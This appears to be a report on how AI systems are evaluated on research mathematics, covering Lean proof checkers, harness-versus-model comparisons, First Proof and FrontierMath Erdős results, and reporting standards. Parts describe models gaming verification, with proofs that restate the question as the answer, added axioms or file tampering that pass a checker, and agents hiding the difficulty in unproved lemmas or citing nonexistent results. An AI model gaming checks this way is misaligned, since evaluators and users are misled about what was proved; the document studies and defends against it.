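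Most of the original 215 successes did not depend on a hint that was hard to find, since GPT-OSS-120B found every withheld answer in miniF2F. Liu and colleagues think the prover did badly alone partly because its training had not included statements with two gaps. For a complete system, being given the answer added closer to 14 successes (215 compared with 201). On PutnamBench, GPT-OSS-120B found 293 of the 340 withheld answers, but the prover completed only 19 of the corresponding proofs, so the main difficulty there was writing the formal proof.

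In Hard Mode, a system can also restate the question as its answer. Asked for all x with x² = 4, it can define its answer as "the set of all x with x² = 4". Lean then accepts a one-step proof that the answer is correct, because both sides are the same by definition. Liu and colleagues often saw such proofs when the prover worked alone or when GPT-OSS-120B found the answer and rewrote the statement in a single step. They removed these proofs by hand. Counting every proof that Lean accepted would have produced a higher score.

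### What a strict checker must guarantee

Models that write Lean code can also, deliberately or by accident, submit a file that compiles without proving the intended theorem. A strict checker compares the submission with the evaluator's own copy of the problem and must guarantee four things:

- **The statement is identical.** A theorem that merely resembles the target does not count.
- **The definitions are unchanged.** If a submission could redefine "prime" to include every number, the twin prime conjecture would be easy to prove.
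- **There are no extra assumptions.** The proof may use Lean's three standard axioms, but it may not add the conjecture as a new axiom or leave a "sorry" in place.
- **Lean's kernel checks the proof afresh.** The kernel is the small core program that verifies proofs. It must go through the whole submission again in a clean installation, because code in the submitted file could have bypassed the first check.

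For OEIS Open, the model works in an isolated container, and only its Lean source file leaves that container, so tampering with the model's copy of Lean achieves nothing. Evaluators still have to trust the kernel, the checker and the isolation.

SafeVerify and Comparator are two independent checkers built for this purpose. Adamczewski ran both on the same submissions from Claude Opus 4.8. SafeVerify accepted solutions to 147 of the 492 conjectures, and Comparator accepted solutions to 144. Comparator rejected the submissions for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory. The checkers disagreed on seven conjectures in total, although their scores differ by only three. Both numbers are smaller than the standard error of the score, which is about ten conjectures.

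Future versions of OEIS Open will use Comparator, as ArXivLean and FrontierMath Erdős already do. Lean's public leaderboard, lean-eval, also requires submissions to pass Comparator. The leaderboard is biased against Aristotle, an AI theorem prover, because the organiser usually dropped a problem as too easy if a single query to Aristotle could solve it. The organiser discloses this bias, but no proof checker can correct for it.

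### Problems that ask for an object

The solution to some open problems is a graph, a formula or an algorithm that is hard to find but easy to test. HorizonMath is a benchmark of 101 such problems. Some require an exact formula for a number known only numerically, and the benchmark accepts a formula if its value matches a high-precision reference value. A model could pass by copying out the digits, so a second model rejects answers that contain hard-coded constants or merely run a numerical solver.

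A numerical match is strong evidence but not proof. For example, e raised to the power π√163 differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth. Checking more digits would expose this coincidence, but no finite number of digits can rule out every coincidence. HorizonMath says that accepted formulas are "best regarded as conjectures until proven".

The 50 problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems come from working mathematicians, and each problem has its own verification program. Some of these programs accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity", which meant a model could have solved either problem and received no credit.

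This kind of verifier also cannot give credit for showing that the requested object does not exist. The benchmark's creators estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so the highest possible score is between 60% and 90%. A Lean benchmark can avoid this by accepting a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, but many more problems then require the model to write a long formal argument.

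### Erdős problem 741

Even a strict checker cannot resolve ambiguity in a question. The first part of Erdős problem 741 concerns a set A of whole numbers and the set A + A of all sums of two members of A. If A + A has positive density, can one always split A into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density?

A set's density is the share of whole numbers that belong to it, but that share does not always approach a single value as you count higher. About 11% of the numbers below 1,000 begin with the digit 1. Below 2,000, about 56% do, and the share keeps swinging between roughly these values as the cutoff grows. The set of numbers that begin with 1 therefore has an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9, but no exact density.

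Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their agent on a formal version of the problem that used exact density, and it proved that the answer is no. The problem's curators then changed "density" to "upper density", and the agent proved that the answer is yes. With lower density, the question remains open. Lean can verify both proofs because they concern different statements.

The choice of reading also affects the count of solved problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that their agent had resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved four of them. Problem 741 counts as a fifth under the upper-density reading. For the other two, the agent had settled only some of the parts or a variant.

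## How much of a result belongs to the harness, 2025 to 2026

Gemini 2.5 Pro got very different results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in two harnesses. MathArena had the model write 32 solutions to each problem and pick the best one, which human experts marked. The model averaged 31%, or about 13 of 42 points. A few days later, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang (2025) reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that the same model had solved five of the six problems in their own harness. Five complete solutions are worth 35 points, that year's threshold for a gold medal.

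Their harness is a self-correction loop without an oracle. The model writes a solution, improves it once, then grades it strictly, listing errors and unjustified steps, and revises it. The grading and revision repeat until a solution passes several times in a row.

The two results differ in more than the loop. MathArena's experts gave partial marks and averaged them over repeated runs, while Huang and Yang counted the solutions they themselves judged complete. In the first version of their paper, the prompts for two problems suggested a method, induction for one and analytic geometry for the other. Still, MathArena's 31% already included a choice among 32 attempts, so the loop was compared with a stronger baseline than a single attempt.

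### Who marks the proof inside the loop

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a paper on training Nvidia's Nemotron models, gives the settings of a much larger loop:

1. The model writes 128 proofs of the problem.
2. It marks each proof 64 times. The program accepts a proof only if at least 60 of the marks are readable and every readable mark is favourable.
3. If no proof qualifies, the model writes four revisions of each of the 32 highest-ranked proofs and marks those too.
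4. After eight rounds without an accepted proof, the program submits the one with the highest rank.

This adds up to as many as 1,024 proofs and 65,536 markings for one problem. The rule requires unanimity because a single marking is unreliable. If the model approved a certain flawed proof 90% of the time, 64 approvals in a row would happen only about 0.1% of the time. But a good proof that the model approves 99% of the time would also fail about half the time. Both calculations assume that the markings are independent, which they are not, because a model that tends to miss a certain kind of error can miss it in all 64.

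For this reason, the result depends on a separate jury of models rather than the loop's own approval. A problem counts as solved only if the jury gives the submitted proof full credit.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, measured what happens when a system reviews its own work. Their harness, Ansatz, has several "workers" that propose intermediate results and a separate verifier that reviews them. When they removed the verifier and let the workers review their own results, the workers rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The 206 were not a random sample, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than 10%, but it was well above the 0.4% that the workers rejected.

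### A population of unfinished proofs

When proofs are written in Lean, the harness can check a finished proof without a model, but it can still use models to decide which unfinished proofs deserve more work. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, is built on this idea. Tsoukalas and colleagues used it to resolve 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

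Nexus keeps a shared population of proof sketches, which are Lean files that may still contain gaps marked "sorry". A prover agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro takes a sketch and edits it over many turns, reading Lean's error messages as it goes. It can pass individual gaps to AlphaProof, an older system trained specifically to write Lean proofs. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure, and the prover uses the result to rewrite its plan. The new sketch then joins the population.

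An evolutionary search has to rank its candidates, but Lean only reports whether a proof is complete. Nexus therefore has a cheaper model compare sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. It converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and uses them to choose which sketches to develop next.

Flawed sketches could easily get high ratings. In a sample of failed problems, the top-rated sketches often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. The agent still did this when told not to. Other highly rated sketches relied on "known results" that do not exist.

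Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested how much these added components contributed. They gave the nine Erdős statements that the full system had resolved to a basic agent that used the same Gemini model but had no shared population, ratings or AlphaProof. This agent only edited the file, read Lean's errors and tried again, but it resolved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems but cost about twice as much on most of the others. With smaller models in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the basic agent resolved none of the nine. AlphaProof by itself also resolved none.

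The basic agent kept up with the full system on nine problems that the full system had already solved, which is striking because that choice of problems should favour the full system. But nobody ran the basic agent on the other 344 statements, where it might have solved some that the full system missed. The experiment also provides little evidence about harder problems, where an elaborate search would be most likely to help. The team chose the elaborate version because simple loops were doing badly on competition problems when they planned the project. They attribute the improvement in simple loops since then partly to better models.

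### Three tools and a better model

Adamczewski gave the same 492 conjectures to newer models in a minimal harness. Each model gets a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports how much time and budget remain. It issues a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, until it has a proof or has spent $50. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures (30%), more than three times as many as Nexus. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%.

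Counting only successful attempts, Adamczewski reports an average cost of $10 per solution for Opus 4.8, and the Nexus team estimated roughly $10 for its system. Opus 4.8 also failed on 345 conjectures, at up to $50 each, so its full cost could be as high as $127 per solution. The Nexus estimate likewise excludes the cost of its 448 failures.

A difference in budget is still unlikely to explain the gap. In Adamczewski's runs, the share of conjectures resolved rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, the 21 points between 147 and 44 would require more than a hundredfold difference in budget. Some of Nexus's solutions cost about $50, so its limit cannot have been that low.

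Newer models are a much better explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, GPT-5.5 in April and Opus 4.8 in May. Adamczewski mentions the dates in a footnote, but in the main text he treats the result as support for the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods tend to beat hand-built structure. The comparison cannot show that, because the model and the harness changed together. Separating their effects would require running Gemini 3.1 Pro in the minimal harness or Opus 4.8 in Nexus.

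The paper's ablations give better evidence because they change the harness and keep the model the same. Adamczewski tested three models in three versions of the harness on a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 per conjecture. One version added an offline archive of 476,000 mathematics papers. Another replaced the simple loop with one that had helper agents, a lasting memory, a to-do list and a longer prompt. Neither change helped. Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 28 or 29 conjectures in every version, and the other two models resolved between 36 and 41.

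A score near 40% on 100 conjectures has a standard error of about five points, so the test could have missed a small benefit. The archive had little chance to help, because the OEIS entries for 47% of the full set list no links or references. The richer loop also lacked a shared population of sketches and anything like AlphaProof, so it did not test the design that Nexus used.

Even so, the experiment gives a rough idea of how much the model, the budget and the harness each matter. In the simple harness at $200, the best model, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 29%. Based on the spending trend, a 15-point gain would take about thirty times the budget, and raising the budget from $50 to $200 should add about six points. The richer loop added roughly nothing to the share resolved.

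### What the compiler adds

If elaborate harnesses often add little, some simple components seem to matter a great deal. Ammanamanchi, in *What Helps Agentic Lean Provers?*, a study from the ICML 2026 conference, tested them separately on a fixed set of 100 Lean problems:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 0 |
| Best-of-8 | 3 |
| Compiler feedback, four runs with Gemini models | 5 to 8 |

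Compiler feedback has a fairly clear advantage over a single attempt, but its advantage over best-of-8 is less clear. The best of the four runs solved five more problems than best-of-8. Even if it also solved every problem that best-of-8 did, two equally good methods would produce a 5–0 split in one direction or the other about one time in 16. All four runs beat best-of-8, which adds some support, but they used the same problems and were compared with the same single best-of-8 result.

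Adding more tools and ways to look up theorems did not reliably produce a better prover, but it changed which problems the agent solved and how it approached them. In many failed runs, the agent kept looking things up and testing ideas without ever turning its findings into a finished proof. A prompt with instructions on when to stop exploring might raise such an agent's score.

### The same harness, two models

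So far it has been convenient to talk about a harness as if it were worth a certain number of points. *AIProver* (2026) has results that make this hard to defend. The paper tested ways of translating research mathematics into Lean on 771 items. These are two OpenAI models on the strictest of its measures, first answering in a single turn and then working inside OpenAI's Codex:

| | Single turn | In Codex |
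|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.2% | 34.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 are level in a single turn, but GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 11 points in Codex. Codex raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by nine points and lowered GPT-5.5's by two, although that drop is small enough to be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher still, between 41.9% and 62.4%, in specialised harnesses that also used Codex.

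GPT-5.6 Sol's 34.1% cannot be divided between the model and Codex, because the gain comes from their combination. The score would have been nine points lower without Codex and 11 points lower with the older model in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol is evidently better than the older model at using a harness, which a single-turn evaluation cannot measure.

### First Proof in October 2026

The clearest recent comparison between a model and a harness on research mathematics comes from First Proof. In its October batch, as First Proof (2026) reported, GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built by an academic team, solved nine for $1,888. The four-month-old June results make it possible to compare both of them with their predecessors. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, published a verdict on every solution, and these are the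 totals:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | GPT-5.5 Pro: 5 of 10, $117 | GPT-6 Astra: 7 of 10, $36 |
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 10, $3,186 | 9 of 10, $1,888 |

ProofCouncil's June score is probably one problem too low. On Problem 6, OpenAI's API kept returning errors for longer than the harness's time limit, and ProofCouncil submitted nothing. The referees accepted GPT-5.5 Pro's solution to the same problem, which came from a separate retry. ProofCouncil mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro and did at least as well on every other problem, so Abouzaid and colleagues thought it could plausibly have solved this one too. Scientific American gave the best June score as "six or seven". The October announcement says that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than before, which is true of ProofCouncil only if it gets credit for Problem 6.

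With that credit, ProofCouncil is two problems ahead of the model alone in both June and October, and each does two problems better in October than in June. These gaps might seem to show that the harness adds two problems and the new model adds another two.

Both halves of that conclusion are uncertain. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), ProofCouncil used GPT-6 Astra Pro, two Claude models and a Gemini model as well as GPT-6 Astra. Some of its advantage may come from those models, particularly Astra Pro, rather than its added software. The problems also changed between June and October. The June problems had known solutions of at most eight pages, and the October ones had solutions of up to 12. First Proof also began giving negative marks for wrong solutions. If the October problems were harder, the models improved by more than two problems' worth, but ten problems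 are too few to tell.

Even the difference between nine and seven is weak evidence by itself. In Jiang and colleagues' problem-by-problem scores, ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra failed, and Astra solved one that ProofCouncil failed. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 3–1 would occur in 10 of 16 cases. The June results strengthen the evidence a little, since ProofCouncil solved two problems that GPT-5.5 Pro could not and did no worse on any problem it submitted. One of those two solutions, on a stochastic equation, used a new approach that impressed the referees. A correct proof that the plain model failed to find matters more than one extra point in a score, but it doesn't show how often the harness would produce another.

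Ten problems are enough to show a large difference. Humanize, an open-weight system built on Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 to run on the October problems and solved none of them. Two equally good systems would produce a 7–0 split, in either direction, only one time in 64. GPT-6 Astra solved two more problems than GPT-5.5 Pro at less than a third of the price.

ProofCouncil's harness may have improved the citations more than the proofs. The referees found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions, but only four of Astra's.

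### Harnesses that did not help

ProofCouncil was the most successful harness in both batches. In June, a UCLA harness that used GPT-5.5 Pro solved the same five problems as GPT-5.5 Pro alone, but cost $4,799 instead of $117. Princeton's Momus, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved one problem. Its developers said that an unexpected timeout or similar fault had corrupted at least four of its calls, so the score may reflect a bug more than the design.

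In October, a harness called MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol and solved four problems, three fewer than Astra solved alone. The smaller model may account for some of the gap, and the harness may also have withheld doubtful proofs to avoid negative marks. But a reader who knew only MerLean's score and that it was "built on GPT-6 Astra" would underestimate what Astra can do.

Ansatz, a newer harness from UCLA, apparently does far better. Jiang and colleagues report that it passed all ten of the June problems, counting one partial result, and nine of the October problems. Both counts are based on the harness's own model verifier, and no expert has graded the October solutions. They say the October results are not comparable with the referees' scores. The June total deserves particular caution because First Proof had published the human solutions four months before the paper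 appeared, though this doesn't show that Ansatz used them.

Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of Ansatz one at a time. These reduced versions scored six to eight on the June problems, against ten for the full version. Every part may help, or the full version may have run longer or had better luck. It is hard to tell which with ten problems graded by the harness's own verifier.

### A common harness, the best harness, or the whole system

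Researchers disagree about what these tests should measure. Some want to run every model in the same simple harness. Adamczewski and Bloom take this approach in FrontierMath Erdős, which gives every model the same budget and no human help. They object that the famous solutions of 2026 do not amount to a systematic study. Nobody outside the companies knows how many problems the models tried and failed to solve, or how much help people gave. A common harness addresses those objections and lets anyone repeat the test when a new model arrives.

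The OEIS results support using a minimal harness to compare models. It was cheap and secure, it separated strong models from weak ones, and a richer loop made no visible difference. The *AIProver* results count against treating any one harness as neutral. An evaluator who tested both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a single turn would have called them equal, while one who tested both in Codex would have called the newer model clearly better. The Codex comparison is more relevant to how people will use the models, since hardly anyone will do serious formalization in a single turn.

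Others think an evaluator should look for the best harness available, because a weak one gives false comfort if the purpose is to find out what AI can do or to avoid being surprised by a dangerous ability. First Proof came close to being an example. In late April 2026, the organisers tried the ten June problems on several leading models, including GPT-5.5 at its highest settings, with a limit of 30 minutes, and none were solved. About a month later, the four systems in the official test solved seven between them. The organisers had left the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro out of the April trial because they could not get it with the privacy terms they needed. Anyone who had taken the April result as the state of the art would have been badly wrong by June, even though no new generation of models had come out.

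The Olympiad results support the same conclusion. A score of 31% would have been a poor guide to what a patient user could get from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Nobody knows in advance which harness is best, and the UCLA result shows that a more expensive one is not reliably better. Trying many harnesses and reporting the highest score again risks picking the luckiest run, and luck matters a lot with only ten problems. Even the best harness gives only a lower bound on ability. ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra together solved all ten problems, but ProofCouncil failed the October problem on geodesic boundaries, which GPT-6 Astra solved alone for a few dollars.

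So a success with the best harness shows that the ability exists, provided someone independent has checked the proof, but a failure shows only that the model failed with that harness. This asymmetry may be acceptable for safety purposes, because underestimating a model is the more serious mistake there. It is much less acceptable in a claim that one company's model has overtaken another's.

The remaining view is that only the whole system can have a score, and that the score should be reported with its cost. This fits the evidence on how models and harnesses interact, and it is the natural view for someone who just wants a proof. In October that person could get seven solutions for $36 or nine for $1,888, a difference of $926 for each additional problem. A mathematician with a grant might pay that to prove a difficult lemma, but one without a grant could not, and First Proof raises the concern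 that access to computing may become a barrier to basic research.

But a score for the whole system doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. If First Proof had tested only ProofCouncil, readers couldn't have told whether the rise from six or seven problems to nine came from the models, which the team changed between the batches, or from the software, which it could also have changed. The inexpensive runs of OpenAI's model alone, in both months, suggested that much of the rise came from the new model. Those runs also used a harness, though a simple and common one, with one prompt, one model and no further interaction. OpenAI influenced that harness in June by supplying the prompt, which told the model to work very hard and not to return until it had a complete proof.

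A plain run, which should include the ordinary tools people would give the model, is better evidence of progress in models, while an elaborate run is better evidence of what AI can now do. Published results rarely include both, and they almost never include the old model in the new harness, the comparison that would settle most of these arguments. On the OEIS conjectures, that would mean running Gemini 3.1 Pro with a command line, a text editor and a $50 budget.

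## What evaluators should report

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) restates the claim that AI can do research mathematics in a sentence that uses the word "some" eight times, once for each detail the claim leaves unspecified: the AI tools, the expense, the amount of human supervision, the research tasks, the date, the field, the success rate and the quality of the work. Two people can disagree about the claim simply because they assume different details.

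Most of the public evidence doesn't allow a reader to fill them in, because people have not gathered it "under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom sort Tao's complaint into four shortcomings:

- Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
- They often leave out the number of attempts and the amount of computing.
- Outsiders can't tell how much human mathematicians guided the model.
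- It is often unclear how much of a solution already existed in the literature.

They add a fifth, that nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems. So an older model might have been able to produce a result that looks like a breakthrough for a new one.

OpenAI's 2026 results include examples of the first and third. In August it published solutions to ten open problems and said each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described running an internal model on the ten problems in First Proof's first round. The number of problems was known this time, but according to the technology news site The Stack, researchers had prompted the model along the way and kept no clear record of the transcripts.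 OpenAI thought five of its solutions might be right. It later found a technique that needed no human help, but had tried it on only one of the proofs.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to supply the missing information. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose solution by a human would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It works alone in a public harness without network access and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

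Fixing the list of problems in advance gives the success rate a denominator, and the budget caps the cost. No human takes part, and every model gets the same test. These rules address every shortcoming except the one about prior literature, and choosing open problems addresses that. A solution can still be a small variation on known methods, though, and it can take experts a while to notice.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models tested for the September launch solved none. It disproved problem 74, about colouring graphs, for $218 in 15 hours. It proved problem 126, about the primes that divide sums of pairs of numbers, for $247 in 16 hours. So Tao's sentence can now read: "By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could settle 3% of a set of important Erdős problems, with computer-checked proofs, for at most $300 per attempt and without human help."

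### The wrong price list

The first count was three problems. OpenAI had not published a price for GPT-6 Astra when Epoch AI tested it, but the harness needed one to enforce the $300 limit, so it used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing OpenAI model. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high. Attempts that reached the limit had therefore used between $545 and $572, while the other four models were limited to $300.

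With that larger budget, Astra also disproved problem 1, at a cost of $405. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have 16 subsets, each with a different sum. Erdős conjectured that in any set of n positive whole numbers with this property, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

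Adamczewski and Bloom had kept the token counts, so they recalculated the cost of every attempt at the actual prices and removed any solution that had cost more than $300. Only the solution to Problem 1 had, and removing it lowered the score from 3 of 68 (4.4%) to 2 of 68 (2.9%). They didn't need to repeat the failed attempts, since an attempt that fails with $550 would also have failed with $300.

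The correction avoided discarding the whole run, but it leaves one flaw, which they disclose. The tool that reported Astra's remaining budget also used the wrong prices, so when Astra had spent $300, it showed about $160 spent and $140 left. Astra might have worked differently if the tool had shown the correct balance.

Keeping it seems right, because neither success depended on luck or on the extra money. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of Epoch AI's attempts and problem 126 in all four, each time for $271 or less.

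The uncorrected run's score of 3 of 68 is a fair result for Astra at about $550 per problem, because every attempt had at least $545 and the tool correctly showed what fraction of the budget remained. It isn't comparable with the scores of models that had $300.

Whether problem 1 counts depends on whether the budget is set in dollars or tokens. The disproof cost $405 at Astra's prices, but the same tokens would have cost between $200 and $225 at Sol's. If the limit had been the number of tokens that $300 buys at Sol's prices, Astra would have scored 3. It would also score 3 if OpenAI halved Astra's price without changing the model. Evaluators should report both dollar cost and token count, because users care about dollars but token counts don't change when prices do.

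### Five problems for $220,000

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different versions of the harness. These are its successes across all attempts, including the benchmark run:

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
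| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems (7%) at least once. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems solved none of them.

The $20,000 figure seems to be based on $300 per failed attempt. But 65 attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, so the run probably used about $37,000 of computing at Astra's prices.

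The 7% reflects up to six attempts per problem, while the other models' zeros reflect only one, and Epoch AI warns that the 7% is not a benchmark score. But the extra attempts help show how stable the official score is. Every solution to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and every solution to the other three cost more, so a second run under the official rules would probably score 2 again.

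Astra's lead over the other models is harder to judge. If two equally good models get different results on only two problems, the same model will win both half the time. Astra's repeated successes are unlikely to be luck, but each of the other models tried those two problems only once and may have been unlucky.

By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 originally open problems as solved, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Existing scores are still comparable, because no model Epoch AI had tested by that date had a published training cutoff later than June, and the solutions all appeared after that. A future model that had memorised all 17 solutions could score 25% without solving anything new. The planned remedy is to remove any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all the models on the rest, which would currently leave 51.

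### Twelve things to report

The Erdős run and the earlier cases suggest a list of what a reader needs in order to interpret a score:

1. **The exact model and effort setting.** A single name can cover a pre-release version, a released one and several levels of reasoning effort. On AIME 2025, the larger GPT-OSS model scored 50% at low effort and 92.5% at high effort.
2. **The harness, as code.** A written description will leave out details that its author thinks are unimportant, such as a rule that stops a response at the first colon.
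3. **Tools and network access.** Python added 19 points to o4-mini's score on olympiad problems and almost nothing to some other models' scores. Web access can turn a test of proving into a test of searching.
4. **The budget and the actual spend.** Both should be in tokens as well as dollars, and the spend should include failures. Otherwise a method that succeeds once in a hundred tries appears to cost a hundredth of its real price.
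5. **The number of attempts and the selection rule.** The same model can score 30% or 50% depending on how eight attempts count.
6. **The checker.** Readers need to know how often it rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones, ideally from a hand-marked sample of both.
7. **What happened to failed runs.** An evaluator can retry a broken connection, leave the problem out or mark it wrong. Eight of Grok 4's 48 problems on FrontierMath Tier 4 had such failures.
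8. **The version of the problem set.** Repairs can raise a score by more than 20 points, as they did for GPT-5.5. This entry should also state who had access to the problems and which ones had published solutions before the model's training cutoff.
9. **Error bars.** They should allow for related problems and, on small test sets, for variation between random seeds.
10. **The baseline, rerun in the same setup.** A score copied from an older paper brings that paper's prompt, parser and token limit with it.
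11. **Ablations.** These are necessary only if the evaluator credits a particular component. LEGO-Prover's library of lemmas seemed to explain its lead until somebody switched off the sharing.
12. **Transcripts.** They should include every message from a human, since that is the only way to see how much guidance the model received.

If an evaluator can publish only one of these besides the score, the best choice is the transcripts with their token counts, because they let others correct mistakes later. Epoch AI could correct Astra's score only because it had the token counts, and Hugging Face had to look at the responses to tell wrong answers from unreadable ones.

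Most of the list can be filled in for the Erdős run:

| Item | FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model and effort | Five named models, one of them a pre-release version; no effort settings in the paper |
| Harness | Public code |
| Tools and network | Command line, text editor, Lean, Python, SageMath, helper agents and 476,000 papers dated up to 2022; no network |
| Budget and spend | $300 and 72 hours; costs given for each solution, and a range for Astra's failures |
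| Attempts and selection | One attempt, which continues until a proof passes or the budget runs out |
| Checker | Comparator |
| Failed runs | No rule in the paper for the benchmark run; the count of extra attempts excludes them |
| Problem set | 68 conjectures, open in August 2026, with a public list of later solutions |
| Error bars | One standard error either way |
| Baseline | All five models in the same harness |
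| Ablations | None on these problems; on the OEIS conjectures, the paper archive and richer loop made no difference |
| Transcripts | Linked for Epoch AI's own solutions, where published |

The missing effort settings are easy to add. Using a pre-release model is a more serious problem, because an outsider who reruns the test with the released version can't be sure that it is the same model.

A few of the entries also need interpretation. Comparator guarantees that a proof matches the Lean statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem, and Epoch AI used AI to write 18 of the 68 statements. Bloom reviewed them all, and Epoch AI is looking for more expert reviewers. Writing an argument in Lean can also cost more than finding it. An earlier AI solution, to Erdős's unit distance problem, grew from 18 pages to 1.2 million lines of code when people formalised it, mostly because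 it relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model could find a proof like that and run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

Error bars need care when scores are near zero. For Astra's 2 of 68, the standard error is about two percentage points. For a score of zero, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model that solves 4% of such problems on average would still fail all 68 about 6% of the time. The conjectures are also not all independent. Three of them concern the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each conjecture proposes one of these numbers. Proving any one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could add three points to the count, more than Astra's total score.

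### Other people's lists

Several researchers have proposed reporting standards, and the gaps in each standard tend to reflect the kind of test its authors had in mind.

*A Sober Look*, by Hochlehnert and colleagues, has the most useful advice on randomness, including repeated runs and sampling settings. But it covers only small open models that answer contest questions in a single response, so it is little help with tools, spending or human guidance.

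*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model*, a proposal from the ICLR conference, directly addresses claims about unsolved problems. It divides a system into the model, the scaffold and the "world", meaning the workspace and the knowledge available to the system. For each part, a report covers identity, policy, budget and trace, which makes a grid of up to 12 entries. For the Erdős run, "no network access" would be a policy for the world, and a transcript would be a trace. The researchers used the grid to audit public claims that AI had solved open problems, and found that the reports lacked information needed to separate the model's contribution from its environment's. The grid has no entry for chance or for how an older model would have done.

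The standard in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) covers AI agents in general. It is described as having six items, but only five are listed: the model and its reasoning budget, the harness, the environment, the outcomes, and the repeated trials with their costs. Its best idea is to report separately the attempts a system made, the attempts it completed, and the attempts that someone outside has verified. Under the standard, evaluators should also give a multi-agent system and a strong single agent the same total budget, which many of the debate papers did not do. The standard has no item for faults in the problems or the answer key, although these caused the largest distortion in FrontierMath.

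METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, suggests that a raw score is good enough if extra spending would hardly change it. If spending makes a large difference, the measure has to take it into account. Spending made a large difference in the Erdős run. Astra would have solved nothing with a limit of $200, but it solved two problems with $300 and three with $545. Reporting all three results is more informative than reporting any one of them.

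*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) goes further and separates the cost of building a system from the cost of running it. This matters for a specialised harness because a team may spend months adjusting its prompts on similar problems and still report a low cost per proof. None of the 12 items above would reveal the cost of that work. The paper's three headings are budgets, mechanisms and information, and again none of them obviously covers mistakes in the problem set.

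### Private problems, secret harnesses and cost

An evaluator that keeps its problems secret can't publish full transcripts, because they would reveal the problems. It can still publish the result for each problem under a code number, so readers can see whether a change in score comes from repaired problems or unchanged ones. It can also withhold some problems from a developer that has access to the rest, as Epoch AI did with OpenAI on Tier 4.

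First Proof keeps its problems secret only until the test is over. It tested the October systems between 2 and 5 October, and on 14 October it published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the source code, the referee reports, the costs and the logs. Because the problems become public, mathematicians have to supply ten new ones for every round. FrontierMath Erdős doesn't need secrecy because its problems are unsolved when chosen, but a quarter of them were solved within about two months. Each approach has a drawback, and a set that stays secret is probably still the best choice for tracking models over several years.

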